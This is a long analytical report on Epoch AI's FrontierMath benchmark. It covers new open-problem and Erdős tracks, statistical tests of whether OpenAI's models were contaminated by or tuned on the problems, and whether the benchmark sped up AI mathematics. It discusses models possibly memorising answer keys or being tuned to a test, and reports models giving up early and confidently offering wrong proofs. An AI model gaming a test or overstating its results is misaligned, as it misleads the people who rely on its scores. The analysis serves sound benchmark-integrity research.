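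The mathematicians who contributed problems to the pilot also guessed how hard each one was, measured by how long the person best placed to solve it would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of success. Their guesses ranged from a few weeks to ten years, and they warned that these might be no better than noise. Epoch AI sorts the problems into four levels of importance. A solution at the lowest level, "moderately interesting", would settle something that at least two teams have worked on, and a solution at the highest would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

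By the end of July the collection had grown to 50 problems, reviewed by an editorial board of three mathematicians. Some of the problems probably can't be solved in the form required. A program can confirm that a mathematical object has the right properties, but it can't confirm that no such object exists. In the FAQ of *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI says that the share of unsolvable problems is very likely more than 10% and that it hopes the share is less than 40%.

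GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think did badly when Epoch AI first tried them on the pilot problems. They could generally solve easier variants with known answers, but on the real problems they tended to fall back on trial-and-error searches, or to identify the problem as open and stop trying.

The first success came from two outsiders, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who got GPT-5.4 Pro to settle a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian had tried several times to prove it. Epoch AI then tested other models and found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 could also solve the problem at least some of the time, so OpenAI's access to the verifiers doesn't explain the result. In July Epoch AI removed a problem about hypergraphs, apparently this one, after deciding in hindsight that it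 wasn't notable enough.

In August a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution to the much better-known problem of finding a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians had found them for many sizes, but not for this one. The researcher credited three people and Anthropic's model Claude, and Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI. Another team found the polynomial that Epoch AI had featured when it launched the pilot. A member of that team said it would probably be impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and the AI contributions, and Epoch AI credited the humans. After several such cases, Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label in September.

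This time any party can buy the verifiers, but in late November 2026 OpenAI was still the only one that had. A buyer can check thousands of attempted solutions at once, while everybody else has to email a solution to Epoch AI and wait. This advantage is small when solutions are easy to check. For the Hadamard problem, anyone can write a program that compares the rows of a grid, and Anthropic's team solved it although Anthropic had not bought the verifiers.

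None of this makes *Open Problems* less likely to speed up AI. Epoch AI said at the launch that it hoped to see strong attempts on the problems, and that getting models to persist long enough was an open research question. In July it said it hoped to try techniques from recent AI discoveries in mathematics, share the results and publish any useful code. Developers could use such code to get better results from their own models. This is consistent with what Sevilla had written, since he promised fairness and openness but never said he would avoid helping AI advance.

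### FrontierMath Erdős: open to everyone

The Erdős benchmark goes further toward equal access because everything in it is public, including the software that runs the models. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open. Adamczewski and Bloom write that a solution to any of them would be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it. Fifty of the 68 statements come from Google DeepMind's public library of conjectures written in the proof language Lean.

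Each model gets one attempt per problem, with up to 72 hours of working time and no internet access. GPT-6 Astra produced the only two solutions in the first round. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved no problems.

Astra had solved a third problem in that round, but Epoch AI did not count it. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's price, so the software tracked spending at the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra had therefore been working with nearly twice the intended $300. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and removed the solution that had cost $405, which testers who wanted to please OpenAI could have found an excuse to keep. Removing it lowered Astra's score from 4% to 3%.

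The solution they struck out answers the oldest question on the list, which Erdős posed in 1931. It asks how small the largest member of a set of whole numbers can be if every selection of members has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4 and 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6 and 7, which has a smaller largest member. Erdős conjectured that in a set of *n* numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes if the set is large enough.

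Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, which brought the total to five solved problems. Computing for all attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Most of the other problems got two to five tries each, without success.

Because the benchmark is public, any developer can now run it on unfinished models as often as it likes. Critics objected in 2025 when only OpenAI could do this with FrontierMath. Public access should satisfy those who mainly resented OpenAI's advantage, but it gives those who feared acceleration no reassurance, since Epoch AI has now given every company the same opportunity. Models score only 0% to 3%, so the benchmark is still too hard to be much use for comparing model variants, but that may soon change.

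By 29 October, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Epoch AI doesn't count outside solutions toward a model's score. Later models may learn the published proofs in training, so Epoch AI suggests comparing those models only on the problems that were still open when their training data ended.

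## Did OpenAI train or tune on the problems?

OpenAI denies having trained or tuned o1 or o3 on the FrontierMath problems. In January 2025 its researcher Nat McAleese wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data "to guide the development of o1 or o3, at all". According to bruce's summary, he added that OpenAI had not trained on any data derived from FrontierMath, inspired by it or aimed at it. He was "extremely confident" because, he said, OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after it froze the training data and had looked at o3's scores only after it picked the version to announce.

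This specific denial covers both charges. It rules out contamination, because training data that OpenAI had already frozen can't contain problems that arrived later. It also rules out tuning by choosing between versions, because a team can't use scores it hasn't seen. By mentioning "inspired" data, McAleese also excluded imitations of the problems. The verbal agreement with Epoch AI had left unclear whether it covered those.

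The dates are consistent with his account. Work on the problems seems to have started around September 2024, and the version that OpenAI used to test o3 dates from 26 November, 24 days before the announcement. OpenAI may have received earlier batches, but it had them for a few months at most. To train on them, it would have had to change its training plans almost as soon as they arrived.

OpenAI also had a reason not to train on the problems, since a company that trains on its own test can no longer use it to find out whether a new method works. McAleese called hard, uncontaminated benchmarks very valuable. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had not trained on the problems, and said it had no incentive to lie about internal benchmark results. He knew the problems and the people involved, so his opinion is some evidence, although OpenAI was paying for his project.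 His point about incentives is less convincing, because OpenAI presented the 25% score at a public launch, where a high score has obvious commercial value.

### What the denial leaves out

Before McAleese's denial, the contractor meemi repeated a second-hand report that OpenAI used the problems "for validation". Meemi later wrote that if McAleese was right, spreading the report had been misleading. But the report and the denial may both be true, because "validation" can mean either choosing between unfinished models or checking a finished one, which OpenAI certainly did with o3.

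McAleese's reasons apply most directly to the version of o3 that OpenAI announced in December 2024. OpenAI released a different version to the public in April 2025, and by then it had seen FrontierMath results for months. His general statement about "o3" doesn't distinguish between versions, but the order of events he described is not evidence about work done after the announcement.

OpenAI does not seem to have made a similar statement about any later model. It could not reuse the same argument, because it had most of the problems well before it launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and almost two years before GPT-6 Astra. An assurance about those models would have to describe how OpenAI kept the problems out of its training data and who was allowed to run the test. Without one, the public has only the verbal agreement, which does not cover tuning.

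### What memorized solutions would do to the scores

Epoch AI withholds some solutions from OpenAI, so anyone with the results for each problem can look for contamination without seeing OpenAI's training data. A model that has learned the solutions OpenAI has should do better on those problems than on the problems whose solutions were withheld.

Suppose a model can solve 40% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 by its own reasoning, and has also memorized a fifth of the 237 solutions OpenAI has. It would score 52% on those 237 problems, because memory would help with a fifth of the 60% it couldn't otherwise solve. It would still score 40% on the 53 held-out problems, and the 12-point gap would be the sign of contamination.

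Epoch AI has published splits of this kind for three OpenAI models. It reported that five of the eight Tier 4 problems GPT-5 Pro solved over two runs were held out. For GPT-5.2 Pro, it gave the results on both sets and concluded that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". For GPT-5.4 Pro, it gave percentages for both parts of the benchmark and said the difference was not statistically significant in either. The table converts the percentages into numbers of problems, and the last column is a new calculation.

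| Model | Part of the benchmark | Solved where OpenAI has the solution | Solved among held-out problems | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | 0.22 |

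The *p*-value is the probability of a split at least as unlikely as the one observed if it makes no difference whether a problem was held out. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its *p*-value is below 0.05. The values here come from Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers because it counts combinations.

GPT-5.2 Pro's result shows how the test works. Imagine 48 cards, one for each private problem in Tier 4, of which 20 are red (held out) and 28 are black. Someone shuffles them and deals 15, the number of problems the model solved. On average, 6.25 of the 15 will be red. The probability of exactly *k* red cards is

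C(20, *k*) × C(28, 15 − *k*) / C(48, 15),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cards from *n*. The model solved ten held-out problems, and the probability of dealing ten or more red cards is 2.0%. A two-sided test also counts equally unlikely results in the other direction, which here means two red cards or fewer. Their probability is 0.7%, so the total is 2.7%, or about 0.03.

The result is therefore hard to attribute to chance, but it is the opposite of what contamination should produce. GPT-5.2 Pro did much better on problems that OpenAI had never received than on those it had received with full solutions. The most likely explanation is that the 20 held-out problems are easier for AI models.

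The other two Tier 4 results add less evidence than two independent tests would, because all three models worked on the same 48 problems and solved many of the same ones. If the held-out set happened to get more of the easy problems, all three models would tend to score higher on it.

### How large a gap could chance produce?

Only the Tiers 1–3 result for GPT-5.4 Pro points toward contamination. The model scored 10 points higher on the problems OpenAI had solutions to, but 53 held-out problems are too few for a gap of that size to be strong evidence.

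When a model solves about half the problems, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/237 + 1/53)) ≈ 0.076,

or 7.6 percentage points. Chance alone will produce a gap of more than about twice that only one time in twenty, so the gap has to reach about 15 points before it stands out. The true advantage behind GPT-5.4 Pro's result could plausibly be anywhere from 25 points in favor of the problems with solutions to 4 points in favor of the held-out ones.

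A lot of contamination could go unnoticed within that range. A 15-point advantage on 237 problems means solving about 36 more of them, enough to raise a model's total score on Tiers 1–3 by 12 points. The test would detect a true advantage of that size only about half the time, because luck would reduce the observed gap as often as it increased it. Giving OpenAI more problems would hardly help, since most of the uncertainty comes from the small held-out set.

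The test is even less sensitive on Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the tier's problems. A statistically significant result suggesting contamination would have required at least 14 of those to be among OpenAI's 28 and at most 4 among the 20 held out.

The results for Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4 can also be combined for GPT-5.4 Pro. If access made no difference, about 26.5 of the 145 problems it solved in Tiers 1–3 and 7.5 of the 18 it solved in Tier 4 should have been held out, for a total of 34. The actual total was 33. This close match suggests that access gave no advantage, but easy held-out problems in Tier 4 could be hiding a real advantage in Tiers 1–3.

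None of these splits covers o3, the model that started the dispute. In January 2025 many people expected the held-out problems to show whether o3's score was real, and one commenter suggested a prediction market on whether o3 would do as well on them. Epoch AI later published an overall score for the public version of o3, but apparently no split. There don't seem to be public splits for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra either.

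Astra missed only one of the 41 private problems in Tier 4, so a split is hardly necessary. Unless OpenAI has received more of them since v1, Epoch AI still holds out between 13 and 20, and Astra missed at most one of those. It therefore did not need memorized solutions to score in the nineties. However, Epoch AI had by then tested many OpenAI models on the held-out problems, so the questions had probably passed through OpenAI's servers several times. One commenter in the 2025 discussion had once called it quite unlikely that a company would collect questions from its logs. The commenter had since become less sure, but still put the odds at 2 to 1 or better against OpenAI doing so.

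### The problems OpenAI's models could not solve

A model that had memorized the answer key would rarely fail on the problems in it, and OpenAI's models failed on many of them. The public version of o3 solved about 29 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. Even if all 29 were among the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had, o3 got about 88% of those 237 wrong. GPT-5.2 Pro failed on 23 of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had in full. This evidence doesn't depend on whether the held-out problems are easier or harder than the others.

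Repeated runs are stronger evidence than a single run, because a model might reproduce a half-remembered solution only occasionally. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on Tiers 1–3. GPT-5 solved 134 problems at least once and failed on the other 156 every time. At most 53 of those 156 could have been held out, so OpenAI had the solutions to at least 103 problems that GPT-5 never solved.

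More attempts brought smaller and smaller gains. Doubling the number of runs from one to two raised the share of problems solved at least once by 5.4 points, while doubling it from 16 to 32 raised the share by only 1.5. Epoch AI then picked ten problems at random from those that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none of them. OpenAI probably had solutions to about six or more of the ten. If GPT-5 had memorized any of those solutions, it didn't produce them in 132 attempts, so they can't have raised its score much.

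Google did not have the solutions, but its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored 29% on its only run, the same as the single-run average of GPT-5, OpenAI's model from the same time. The conditions differed, since staff tested Gemini by hand in a web app. Even so, if OpenAI had a large hidden advantage, GPT-5 would have to be much worse at mathematics than Gemini and have made up exactly the difference from memory, which is possible but not very likely.

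The overlap between the problems that different models solved is weaker evidence. Epoch AI sorted its runs into six groups. Of the 165 problems that any model had ever solved, 140 had been solved by runs in at least two groups. Epoch AI concluded that models from different developers have fairly similar skills. But three of the six groups consisted entirely of OpenAI models, which could all have learned from the same solutions, so counting only the overlap between OpenAI's models and other developers' models would be more informative.

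One exception is the 14 problems that only ChatGPT agent solved, a result Epoch AI attributes to web search. Knowing how many of them were held out would settle little. OpenAI has the solutions to 82% of the problem set, so it should have them for 11 or 12 of the 14, and it would have them for all 14 by chance about once in 18 times. If several of the 14 were held out, that would support Epoch AI's explanation, since OpenAI had no solutions to those problems for the model to learn.

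### Solutions the authors did not expect

A model's route to an answer can also show whether it has learned the official solution. Models solved two of Jay Pantone's problems by shortcuts he had not intended. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved one problem with the help of a 2011 preprint, which the problem's author did not know about, according to Epoch AI. A model that had learned the official solutions would more likely have followed them. These are only a few examples out of hundreds of problems, though, and a model that took an unusual route could still have memorized the final answer.

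The number theorist Ken Ono gave a mostly favorable review of a model's solution to his problem but found the explanation somewhat lacking in rigor. A weak explanation can make a reader suspect that the model knew the answer and filled in the reasoning afterwards, but it would also be unsurprising on a test that gives no credit for a proof.

The 2026 corrections also suggest that GPT-5.5 did not rely on the old answers. The model came out before the corrected set, so if it had memorized the old answers, it should have lost points wherever the right answer changed. Instead, its Tier 4 score roughly doubled. Different test settings probably account for part of the rise, and OpenAI may have known some of the corrections early, since it had noticed errors itself. Even so, a model that relied on the old answers would be unlikely to improve so much.

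### Why the comparison needs other developers' models

The held-out comparison assumes that both sets of problems are equally hard, and there is little reason to expect this in Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI finished the held-out set after OpenAI had received many of the other problems. If mathematicians wrote most of the held-out problems later, those problems may have been harder, because the mathematicians knew more by then about what AI could do. GPT-5.4 Pro would then do worse on them even without contamination.

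Errors in the benchmark could have the same effect. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the original problems but doesn't say how many of those were held out. If the errors were spread evenly, about 23 of the 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3 would have been faulty. If 28 were faulty instead, and nobody could get credit for a faulty problem, GPT-5.4 Pro would have solved 88% of the sound problems in both sets, and the 10-point gap would disappear. That is only five more than an even spread would give, so errors are a serious alternative explanation.

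Errors are less likely to explain the Tier 4 result. Under the same assumption, they would account for GPT-5.2 Pro's gap only if nearly all 19 faulty problems in that tier were among OpenAI's 28 problems. An even spread would put about 11 there.

The best way to separate difficulty from contamination is to compare an OpenAI model with one from a company that never had the solutions. In OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scores 43.8% on Tiers 1–3 and GPT-5.4 Pro scores 50.0%. On the held-out problems, GPT-5.4 Pro scores 42%, slightly below Opus 4.7's overall score. Interpreting this comparison requires knowing how Opus 4.7's score splits between the held-out problems and the rest. Epoch AI has not published that split, so the Opus figures in this table are invented to match its overall score.

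| | Where OpenAI has the solution | Held out | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro (actual) | 52% | 42% | – |
| Opus 4.7, first possibility | 46% | 35% | The held-out problems are harder for everyone |
| Opus 4.7, second possibility | 44% | 44% | OpenAI's lead comes only from problems whose solutions it has |

The second possibility would be a warning sign but not proof, since either result could be luck. A more sensitive method is to look only at problems that exactly one of the two models solved. Suppose there are 70 of these and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 44, or 63%. If access made no difference, it should also have solved about 63% of the held-out problems in this group. This removes most of the effect of difficulty, because both models faced the same problems. But only about 13 of the 70 would be held out, so Epoch AI would have to combine results from many pairs of models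 to learn much.

A different weakness affects only Tiers 1–3, where OpenAI has the statements of the held-out problems but not their solutions. If it trained on solutions produced by its own models or by hired mathematicians, scores could rise on both the held-out problems and the others, leaving no gap between them. The economist Romer had hired mathematicians in mind. Training on the models' own solutions could happen without any intent to cheat, for example if a team gave a model a large collection of problems and then trained it on the answers that most attempts agreed on. Tier 4 is safer because OpenAI did not receive its 20 held-out problems in any form.

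### Tuning leaves almost no gap

Comparing scores on the problems OpenAI has with scores on the held-out problems is a reasonable test for contamination but a poor one for tuning. Suppose OpenAI tests ten versions of a training method on its copy of the problems and keeps the best. If that version is better at mathematics, it will also do better on the held-out problems. Both scores will rise together, so the comparison will look the same as if OpenAI had never used its copy.

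Tuning can also inflate a score, because the version that scores highest is usually a little lucky. Suppose ten versions are equally good and each would solve 40% of a very large set of such problems. On 237 problems, their scores will typically vary by about 3 points in either direction, and the best of the ten will score about 45% on average. That version will still score about 40% on the held-out problems. The 5-point gap is only a third of the size required for the test to detect it reliably, so this inflation would nearly always go unnoticed. Some of it would also disappear when Epoch AI ran the model again, because part of the luck is specific to a single run.

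Other uses of the problems would be just as hard to detect. If OpenAI had used the written solutions to check an AI grader, as *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* suggested it might, a better grader would have helped its models on hard mathematics problems in general, including the held-out ones.

Epoch AI's finding of "no evidence of over-fitting" is therefore correct, but it doesn't rule out the tuning that critics worried about. They expected OpenAI's private copy to make its models better, and the held-out comparison can detect only score gains that don't carry over to new problems. The best evidence against tuning for o1 and o3 is still McAleese's assurance, and there is almost no public evidence either way for later models.

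### Records that could settle the question

Epoch AI could use data it already has to publish split scores for every model it has tested, including those from Google and Anthropic, without revealing any problems. It could also recalculate the old splits without the faulty problems, and say how many problems of each kind remain in v2 and how it chose the held-out set.

The errors in v1's answer key could help reveal memorization, because a model would rarely guess the same wrong answer. If OpenAI's models often gave the official wrong answer while other developers' models gave the right one or a different wrong one, memorization would be the obvious explanation. One such match would prove little, since a model can make the same mistake as the problem's author, but ten would be hard to explain any other way. Epoch AI could check its old logs for these matches.

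Epoch AI could also ask authors to change the numbers in their problems so that the answer changes but the method doesn't. A model that can solve the original should usually solve the new version too, while one that has memorized only the answer will fail. GPT-5.2 Pro passed one informal test of this kind when it solved a harder formulation of Joel Hass's problem.

Only OpenAI can supply the records needed to check McAleese's account, which depends on four dates: when OpenAI froze the training data, when it downloaded the problems, when it chose the version of o3 to announce, and when it first looked at that version's scores. If OpenAI kept ordinary logs, an outside auditor could confirm the order of these dates in an afternoon without seeing how the model works.

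An auditor could also search the training data for the problems, which is easier because their answers can be distinctive. The answer to one public sample problem, as Epoch AI first printed it, was 281718171540, a twelve-digit number that would almost never appear in unrelated text. The auditor could give OpenAI a search program and receive only a list of matches. Searching for answers alone would miss rewritten problems and solutions that never state the final answer, so the program would also need to look for distinctive phrases and formulas.

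To check for tuning, an auditor would most need a list of every time OpenAI ran FrontierMath, with the date, the model and what the team did next. A few runs on finished models shortly before each launch would support OpenAI's account. Hundreds of runs on small experimental models would suggest that the critics were right about tuning, especially if the teams then kept the versions that scored best. Logs alone might not show why a team made a choice, so the auditor would also have to read the discussions around it. OpenAI would be reluctant to show those to outsiders, since they contain much of what it knows about building models. A written statement on how it has used FrontierMath since o3 would reveal far less of that knowledge, and employees could contradict the statement if it were false.

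## Did the benchmark speed up AI mathematics?

AI models became far better at mathematics in the two years after Epoch AI released FrontierMath, but they might have done so without it. Whether the benchmark sped up progress depends on when a model as good at mathematics as GPT-6 Astra, which appeared in September 2026, would have appeared if Epoch AI had never built the test. If it would have taken until March 2027, for example, the benchmark saved the companies six months.

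We can't know how AI mathematics would have progressed without FrontierMath, but a benchmark can speed up progress in several ways, which leave different evidence. FrontierMath could have given OpenAI about 300 problems to train on, or a private test for choosing between methods. Its fame could also have led every company, including those that never saw the problems, to put more effort into mathematics.

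### Training on 300 problems

If OpenAI had trained on the problems, its models should have improved a lot on FrontierMath and very little on other mathematics. Scores on the held-out problems don't clearly show this pattern, and there was too little material to train on for a large effect.

Reasoning models owe much of their mathematical skill to reinforcement learning. The model tries a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training strengthens whatever the model did in its successful attempts. If the model never solves a problem, there is nothing to strengthen. The models that Epoch AI tested for the benchmark's release in November 2024 solved at most 2% of FrontierMath. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the private problems in Tiers 1–3, and at that rate a model would have solved fewer than five of them. In 2025, o4-mini solved a third of the private problems in these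 tiers at least once in 20 runs, and GPT-5 solved nearly half in 32 runs. At those rates, o4-mini would solve about 80 of OpenAI's 237 problems at least once, and GPT-5 about 110.

Mint reports that OpenAI trained a model on thousands of basic mathematics problems in 2021. The model scored 55% on a grade-school test, slightly below a group of children aged nine to twelve. OpenAI surely had many more problems by late 2024, so another hundred, even very good ones, would have made little difference.

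A model could also have learned from the experts' written solutions to problems it couldn't solve itself, and OpenAI could have used the problems as patterns for thousands of new ones. Nat McAleese's denial covers both uses for o1 and o3. OpenAI has given no such assurance about later models, but Google and Anthropic evidently found enough to train on without these patterns. Training on the problems probably contributed almost nothing to progress in AI mathematics.

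### Developers with and without the problems

A private test for choosing methods would have made OpenAI's models better at mathematics in general. OpenAI should then have pulled ahead of companies that had to wait for Epoch AI to test their finished models, especially from 2025, when models began solving enough problems for the scores to distinguish good methods from bad.

The table compares OpenAI's leading published results on Tier 4 with those of developers that had no copy of the problems. Scores are the number of problems solved, out of 48 until May 2026 and out of 41 in the corrected set after that. The last column gives the model that then ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single measure of general ability. The rankings come from Epoch AI and, for September, from Lee.

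| Date | OpenAI | Developer without the problems | Lead on Tier 4 | Top of the general index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro: 6 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: 5 | OpenAI by 1 | GPT-5 Pro |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5 Pro: 6 | Gemini 3 Pro: 9 | Google by 3 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Jan 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro: 15 | Gemini 3 Pro: 9 | OpenAI by 6 | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro: 18 | AI co-mathematician: 23 | Google by 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
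| Jun 2026 | GPT-5.5: about 31 | Claude Fable 5: 36 | Anthropic by 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: 40 | Claude Fable 5: 36 | OpenAI by 4 | GPT-6 Astra |

The lead changed hands five times in eleven months, although OpenAI had its copy the whole time. The company that led Tier 4 also had the top model on the general index, except in May, when the record came from a system of agents that the index doesn't cover. Some of this match is automatic, because FrontierMath is one of the benchmarks in the index. Even so, the simplest reading is that whoever had the strongest model at the time also did best on FrontierMath.

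OpenAI took about three months to pass Anthropic's Fable 5 on Tier 4 after that model's release in June. If the private copy had saved OpenAI six months, it would have needed about nine without it, even though its best model was less than one point behind Fable 5 on the general index. That would mean OpenAI was much weaker at mathematics than at most other things, which is possible but hard to reconcile with how much its staff care about the subject. An advantage of a few weeks is easier to believe, but this comparison is too rough to detect one.

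Critics could still argue that the private test helped OpenAI find a better method, which rivals then copied, so that everyone moved faster and the gap closed again. Companies do learn from one another's products, papers and former employees. But OpenAI released o1, the model its rivals set out to match, in September 2024, when Epoch AI's mathematicians were only starting on the problems. Any copied discovery would therefore have to be later and less visible than o1.

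None of this affects the argument about a public prize, because Google and Anthropic could see the same scores as everyone else. If a famous test led all three companies to assign more people to mathematics, they would all have improved faster, and the gaps between them could still be the same as in the table.

### Olympiads, First Proof and Erdős problems

Results in other kinds of mathematics can show whether companies merely got better at FrontierMath's format, which requires a computed answer but no proof. There was some reason to suspect this in early 2025. The post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that models did worse on the writer's own tests than their FrontierMath scores had suggested, and attributes this mainly to the kind of problem. The writer also found it suggestive that OpenAI had not boasted about results on International Mathematical Olympiad problems,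 which require full proofs.

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that its experimental model had earned 35 of 42 points on that year's Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, the model worked for two sessions of four and a half hours, as the students did, without internet access or software tools, and three former medallists graded its proofs. A model that had learned only FrontierMath's format would not have done this well.

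First Proof, a set of research problems from mathematicians' unpublished work, is a harder test. The Sociable reports that in the first round, in February 2026, AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two of the proofs were correct. A few weeks earlier, GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 31% of FrontierMath's Tier 4. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Pro got four or five of ten new problems right in June. A system from two European universities, built around the same model but able to consult Claude and Gemini when stuck, got six or seven.

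The two rounds used different problems, so the rise from two to four or five is only a rough measure. Proof-writing seems to have lagged behind FrontierMath scores but improved along with them. Developers' focus on FrontierMath could have caused the lag, but so could the greater difficulty of proofs, because one bad step invalidates a proof, while a model can sometimes reach a correct number by a flawed argument.

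Developers with and without FrontierMath have solved open problems left by Paul Erdős. The Decoder reported in June 2026 that an OpenAI model had recently solved a longstanding one, as had Anthropic's Claude Mythos. OpenAI's early claims about these problems were misleading. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck first announced ten solutions that the company's models had mostly found by searching the literature. He has since counted more than ten solutions that are new and worth publishing.

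In the first round of the Erdős benchmark, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none, which is only weak evidence that Astra is ahead. If the models were equally good, and each was equally likely to be the one that solved each problem, Astra would have solved both one time in four.

Together, these results show that the progress was real and extended well beyond one format. They are weaker evidence about the private test, because if OpenAI had used FrontierMath to help choose a method, that method would have improved its Olympiad proofs too.

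### When progress sped up

By Epoch AI's estimates, AI progress sped up before FrontierMath came out, so the benchmark could not have started the speed-up. Epoch estimates that the best score on its general index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, seven months before FrontierMath's release. It also found a smaller speed-up of 40% in October 2024 in the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

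Progress on older mathematics tests was also very fast before November 2024. Mint reports that OpenAI's top model scored 23% on the hardest problems of a high-school competition test in mid-2023. By the end of 2024, OpenAI's best model had scored 95% on that test. Contributors were still writing FrontierMath problems in the last few months of that period, and models take months to build, so the benchmark's fame could have affected only models released well into 2025.

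The benchmark could still have sped up an already fast trend. The general index shows no sign of this. It rose by about 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, or 15 points a year, which is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI gives for the whole period since September 2024. But the index covers many subjects, so a speedup in mathematics alone would be hard to see.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) measures mathematics separately, on a single scale of ability that combines FrontierMath with easier tests such as competition problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted the next six months, then repeated this as they added each data point. On the three measures where progress sped up, including mathematics, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and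 one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

This fits a change that began with o1 in September 2024 much better than one that FrontierMath caused, but the data can't cleanly separate the two. FrontierMath came out only two months after o1, every later reasoning model came out after the benchmark, and several other curves fitted any single measure about as well. FrontierMath is also part of the mathematics scale, so if companies had inflated their scores on it, the scale would rise too fast.

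### Mathematics compared with other fields

If FrontierMath drew effort into mathematics, AI should have improved faster there than in fields without such a target. But the same study found a speed-up at almost the same time in METR's time horizons, which depend mostly on software tasks. Reasoning models can explain both speed-ups, whereas anyone who credits FrontierMath with the one in mathematics needs a different cause for the one in software.

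The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual tasks, with only five attempts and no outside tools. The researchers suggest that companies have not trained their models for such conditions. However, they had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so they might have missed a change.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, which look like the obvious way to compare the two fields but can't show which has improved faster. As Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, a model's predicted score on a test is

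1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and α describes how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates *D* and α from results in all fields together, and then recalculates *C* from the mathematics tests alone. If scores in mathematics have risen unusually fast, the mathematics tests end up with a large α. The calculation then treats the fast rise as a feature of the tests, and the mathematics index grows at about the same pace as the general one.

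The indexes show which models are unusually good at one subject. Astra's mathematics score is four points above its general score. Claude Fable 5.1's software score is three points above its general score and higher than Astra's software score, though OpenAI's launch page calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". OpenAI's access to FrontierMath or a decision by Anthropic to concentrate on programming could have produced this pattern.

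The history of Anthropic's models favors the second explanation. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Claude had the same strength in software, but that the weakness in mathematics had shrunk to a point or less by Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic closed most of that gap without a copy of the problems. The prize might have encouraged it to try, but a company that wanted a good all-round model would have had enough reason without it.

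Ability in different fields also tends to rise together. Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank the same models, using a scale on which 1 means identical rankings. The typical agreement was 0.79 between tests in the same field and 0.68 between tests in different fields. Part of this agreement arises only because new models beat those from years earlier at almost everything. Even so, because abilities rise together, a cause that affects mathematics alone can explain less of the progress in mathematics.

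Office work is harder to grade, and models still do worse at it. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the top two on the general index, on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it sets for an employee (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). This doesn't show that progress has been slow, because comparing rates of progress would require testing models from 2023 and 2024 on the same tasks.

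AI has improved very fast at mathematics, and probably faster than at work whose results are hard to check. There is no good evidence that it has improved faster at mathematics than at programming, the most similar field.

### What else pushed mathematics forward

The first rival explanation is reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check. This training suits mathematics and programming equally well, which would explain why progress sped up in both. Epoch AI writes in its acceleration study that companies explicitly targeted these areas, and that automatic checking makes both well suited to this training.

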